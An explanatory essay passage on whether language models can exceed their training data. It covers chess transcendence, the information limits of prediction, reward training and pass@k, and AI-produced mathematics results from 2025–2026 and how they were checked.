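In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) used the difficulty of factoring to argue against the claim that training on human text could not make a model more intelligent than the people who wrote the text. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer chose the factors and multiplied them, but a model that reads "8,633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the model guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes, its log loss on the first factor is log2 21, or about 4.4 bits. The loss is zero if the model can factor the number and knows that the smaller prime comes first. A model can therefore lower its log loss by learning to factor, which the writer didn't need to do.

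Scientific papers are a more ordinary example. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, whereas a model has to predict them from the earlier part of the paper. Finzi and colleagues quote a similar example from Sutskever about murder mysteries. The author may choose the murderer before inventing the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Yudkowsky added that predicting someone's mistakes can take more ability than making them. An actress who can accurately portray a person's mistakes isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person.

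Critics mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. They objected to Yudkowsky's stronger statement that the models' training task "is harder than being an actual human". One commenter on the post replied that human brains also predict what their senses will detect, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison. Yudkowsky agreed with the commenter that predicting text perfectly isn't harder in principle than perfectly performing the tasks humans evolved to solve. He said he had meant only to answer the claim that imitating people can't produce abilities beyond theirs.

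The difficulty of a perfect score is also weak evidence of what a real network will learn. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors and receive your opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. You would have to break the encryption to play perfectly, but you could ignore the message and still win a third of the time. Similarly, a language model can fail to learn factoring and lose only a few bits on rare lists of primes. Yudkowsky himself didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also objected that the title describes what the models are, while the argument covers only their training task. The argument removes one reason to expect models to stop at human level, but it isn't evidence that any model has surpassed that level.

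### Chess models that outplayed their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained only to predict people's chess moves can play better than any of those people. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. The networks saw only each game's moves and result, not the rules or the players' ratings. They measured each network's strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

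The network trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low temperature, a decoding setting that shifts probability towards the most likely moves. At the lowest setting, 0.001, the network almost always played its most probable move. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay the players it was trained on at any temperature.

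Averaging explains why temperature matters. If k players contribute equally to the training games, the network with the lowest log loss gives move y in position x the probability

p(y | x) = [p1(y | x) + … + pk(y | x)] / k

where pi is the probability that player i would choose that move. A network that draws moves in proportion to these probabilities will do only as well as the players' average, so it can't beat the best of them.

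Now suppose there are two players, an opening expert and an endgame expert. Each always finds the best move in their own phase and picks at random among 20 moves in the other. In both phases, the network gives the best move a probability of (1 + 1/20)/2, or 52.5%, and every other move 2.5%. If the two phases are equally common, each expert finds the best move 52.5% of the time overall, and so does a network that samples from these probabilities. But a network that always picks the most probable move is right every time. It combines the experts' knowledge because their mistakes are spread over so many moves that no single mistake is as probable as the best move.

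This works only if the mistakes differ. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a low temperature makes the network repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the failure of the network trained on players rated up to 1500. Its training games had less varied moves in common positions than the other two sets, so there may have been fewer individual mistakes to remove. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on only three rating limits.

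For the network trained on the weakest players, the lowest temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from avoiding a few serious blunders.

The researchers stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence of new abstract reasoning or solutions that no human expert could find. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The model can use each expert's knowledge where that expert is strongest, or combine knowledge from different experts to answer new questions. The paper's framework doesn't cover models discovering skills that none of the experts had.

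All of this is consistent with the data processing inequality. In the two-expert example, the training games already contained the best moves, but neither player made them reliably. Chiang's analogy compares a model with its entire source, while people who claim that a model can't surpass humans usually compare it with one person at a time.

### Facts that no computation can recover

The inequality does limit every learner. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with another automaton experiment, in which networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells. The researchers hid up to five cells of the starting row. Five hidden cells leave 32 possible starting rows, and the network's input doesn't show which is the real one.

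The loss levelled off at one bit per hidden cell, or 5 bits for five hidden cells. Reaching that level took exponentially more computation as the number of hidden cells grew, because the networks had to work out which starting rows fitted the part of the result they had already seen. Once the loss reached that level, neither a larger network nor more training data reduced it. For the same reason, a model cannot learn the birthdays of people about whom its training text contains no evidence.

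A text can imply much more than it states. Many rough measurements of a mountain's height can together give a more accurate estimate than any one of them, and the axioms of arithmetic imply theorems that nobody has yet proved. Whether a model can work these things out depends on its training and on how much computation it can use. For example, it may be unable to find the factors of a 600-digit number, even though the number determines them. If the text neither states nor implies a fact, the model needs another source of information, such as a search, a measurement or a reward for the right answer.

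## Training by reward and reasoning at length

In pretraining, the model learns from a fixed body of text, and the log loss on that text is both the training objective and a code length. In reward training, the developers supply problems and a way to check the answers, and the model learns from its own attempts.

### One round of reward training

Suppose a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24 and writes eight attempts, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. Two attempts end in 408, the right answer, and six end in other numbers. A checking program gives each right attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25.

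In one common method, the training program subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The changed model writes the next set of attempts. If all eight had been wrong, every number would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

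Over many rounds, this raises the expected reward,

Σ p(y | x) R(y)

where x is the problem, the sum runs over all possible attempts y, and R(y) is the reward for each. Nothing in this formula refers to what people wrote. Suppose that 70% of the web pages answering some question get it right and 30% repeat the same mistake. The log loss on those answers is lowest, at about 0.88 bits each, when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7. The expected reward is highest when that probability is 1. A model that has moved to 0.99 answers better, but it now needs about 2 bits to encode each answer on the web. Reward training can therefore make a model worse at compressing human text and better at the task.

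The reward also provides very little information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so a million attempts provide at most 125 kilobytes, which makes this an impractical way to teach a model facts such as birthdays. But a learner can improve a great deal with little outside information, as AlphaZero did.

### Calculation at answer time

A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, roughly two operations per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations for a one-token answer, and 10,000 times as many if it writes 10,000 tokens. The parameters are the same in both cases. By contrast, a JPEG viewer can't recover more of a picture by running longer.

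Factoring 8,633 shows what the extra calculation can do. A model that has to name a factor at once must find it within one pass through the network. If it can write first, it can work like this:

1. The square root of 8,633 is just under 93.
2. 93² = 8,649.
3. 8,649 − 8,633 = 16, which is 4².
4. So 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97.
5. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633, so the answer is right.

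Each line is easy to produce given the lines above it, which the model can read because they are part of its input. The training text may well have included the rule for a difference of two squares, but it didn't need to include anything about 8,633.

This method is quick only because the two factors are close together. For other numbers the model may have to try several methods, and the check in the last line tells it when to stop. Search of this kind can make a weak model useful. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the checker is reliable, 50 independent attempts include a success with probability

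1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Tools such as calculators and search engines add exact results and facts that the parameters lack.

OpenAI researchers who worked on a model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that they had let it reason for hours and that the gains surprised them. Longer reasoning doesn't help with everything, though. For example, o3-mini's scores on true-belief questions fell.

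### Whether reward training adds ability

Reward training clearly makes a model answer correctly more often. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that the base model could not, or only brings out abilities it gained in pretraining.

To separate the two, they use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They run each problem n times, count the c successes and compute

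pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n would all be failures. With one success in ten attempts, for example, pass@5 is 50%.

Imagine a base model that solves every problem 5% of the time. Reward training turns it into a model that solves 60% of the problems nine times out of ten and the rest never. Their scores would be:

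| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a crossing of this kind in real models. They compared base and reward-trained models from several families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k but fell behind the base models at large k. The trained models' reasoning was also already within the range of what the base models produced. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

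A high score at large k can be misleading, however. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random will be right at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Any model that gives every token some probability will eventually produce any solution, so saying that a solution lies within the base model's range means little without the number of attempts. A user who can't check answers has only the first attempt to rely on, so raising first-attempt accuracy from 5% to 90% is most of the difference between an unusable system and a useful one.

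One common form of reward training should produce Yue and colleagues' result almost by design. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model p0, and maximise

expected reward − β KL(p‖p0)

Here KL(p‖p0) is the extra code length needed to encode the trained model's attempts with the base model, measured with natural logarithms, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible p is

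p(y | x) ∝ p0(y | x) e^(R(y)/β)

So the ideal trained model is the base model with the odds of a right attempt multiplied by a constant. If β is 0.2, the constant is e^5, or about 148. A success rate of 25% on a problem then rises to 98%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to about one in 6,700.

Under the same formula, longer training could get further. If the developers make the trained model the new reference and train again, the factor of 148 applies again, and after three rounds the success rate on the one-in-a-million problem reaches about 77%. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia replied to Yue and colleagues with a longer training run that included such resets and a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems on which its base model had failed in every attempt.

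Real training has another obstacle, because a model that writes eight attempts at a time will almost never solve a problem it gets right once in a million attempts. One way around this is a curriculum, which starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond its base. These replies don't contradict the crossing that Yue and colleagues measured, but they make it less likely that the crossing reflects a general limit on reward training.

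### Sixty-eight open problems

If language models only rearranged solutions in their training text, they couldn't solve a problem whose solution nobody had found. Showing that they can requires checking that the solution is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions.

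In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set up a more controlled test for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It had no human help or internet access, but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

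The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers fixed the formal statement of each conjecture in advance, and Bloom reviewed the statements that a program had drafted. A checker accepted a submission only if it proved the exact statement or its negation, without extra assumptions.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247. The researchers had first calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which gave it nearly twice the intended budget. They excluded a third solution because it cost $405.

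In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so these figures could understate its mathematical ability.

One of the five was Erdős's first listed problem, which he had posed by 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For n = 4 they are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the largest number is 2^n/2. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has it, with a largest number of only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best sets mathematicians had found brought it down to about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for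 large enough n, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as desired.

The models' training ended before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems, so Astra can't have stored this proof. Astra also solved some problems in more than one way. On a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski judged that its six solutions to one problem contained three distinct arguments, as did its four solutions to another.

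The originality of the proofs is harder to judge. The researchers note that a small change to known methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Quanta Magazine describes how AI solved an earlier problem using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

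So the claim that models only rearrange their sources is false if it means that they only reuse existing solutions. If it means that they combine known techniques in new ways, it may be true, but it also describes much of human mathematics. The test also doesn't settle the dispute over reward training, because it didn't compare Astra with its base model.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

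*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That would be about 230 full solutions, or 6% of all the problems OpenAI set. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants it to publish the failed problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

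About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Such a proof removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Epoch's researchers had confirmed this before their test. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so for the October release.

The other 58% depend on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some to contain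 errors, possibly serious ones.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts. Astra's two solutions are still the better evidence, because the researchers fixed the problems, their statements and the budget beforehand and reported every failure.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, and they are at different stages of checking:

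- It published a proof about waves that would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, a question about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction.
- It published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some computations must take, with a Lean version. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are checking it, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999.
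- It claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists studies it.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* also describes a problem with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, so checking the code didn't verify the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

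### Counting bits for a whole system

Proofs like these come from a model that searches, checks its work and uses tools, while the encoding claim covered only a model and a text. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends that claim to whole systems. In this version, the sender and receiver share the model, its tools, the question and a computing budget. Only the message sent for the particular case counts toward the length, and a better system needs a shorter message.

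If the receiver must recover an exact text, the sender uses arithmetic coding as before. If any acceptable answer will do, the sender can use seed coding. A seed is a number that fixes all of a program's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same output. The sender tries, say, 32 seeds, finds one that leads to an acceptable answer, and sends that seed in 5 bits. If none of them works, the sender falls back on encoding a reference answer exactly. The sender uses one more bit to indicate which method it used.

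The value of a component is the average number of bits it saves:

value = code length without the component − code length with it

Qin and Zhang tested this with small models, on samples of about 100 in most tasks:

| Task | Component added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with each line reversed, per byte | A program that reverses lines | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Chess, per move | A list of the legal moves | 9.83 | 6.55 |
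| Factual questions, per answer | The relevant documents | 24.5 | 6.2 |
| Designing a protein that passes set tests | Feedback on failed attempts | 403 | 28 |

Irrelevant documents reduced the number of bits needed for a factual answer only from 24.5 to 21.5, so the measure can distinguish useful evidence from padding. It can also show progress that a success rate would miss. Raising the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10 reduces the measure by 90 bits, but a few hundred attempts would almost certainly all fail before the change and would probably all fail after it.

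The large saving on proteins is less informative than it seems, because nearly all of the 375 bits saved come from feedback cutting the failure rate from 32% to 2%. Under the scheme's rules, a success counts as about 6 bits and a failure as well over 1,000.

Anything the two sides share, including the model's parameters, the chess rules and the retrieved documents, also adds nothing to the message length, just as Chinchilla's parameters didn't count towards the size of the text it compressed. A tool that contained all the answers would reduce the message length to zero. Qin and Zhang recognise this danger and say that the definition needs a limit on program length.

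The compression account also needs a limit on computation. Suppose a sender is helping a receiver prove a theorem in Lean, and any valid proof will do. With unlimited time, the receiver could try every possible proof until the checker accepted one. The sender would then need to send zero bits for any provable theorem, including those that no person or machine has ever proved.

With both limits in place, the measure is well defined but no longer explains much. A system that finds an acceptable answer with probability p needs about log2(1/p) bits to identify a successful seed, so the code length is mostly another measure of how often the system succeeds. It would be equally short whether the system used a stored proof, a general method or a lucky search. Chiang's claim that a search for an exact quotation would never succeed was testable and turned out to be wrong, but no new ability could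 count against an account that treats every success as a shorter message.

The extended account still rules out some things. If a stranger's birthday is equally likely to be any day of the year, and the sender and receiver share no information about it, the sender needs about 8.5 bits (log2 365) to convey it. More searching can't reduce this number, because the receiver can list all 365 dates but has no way to recognise the right one. For a theorem, the receiver can recognise a proof when it finds one, so the only limit is how much computation is available.
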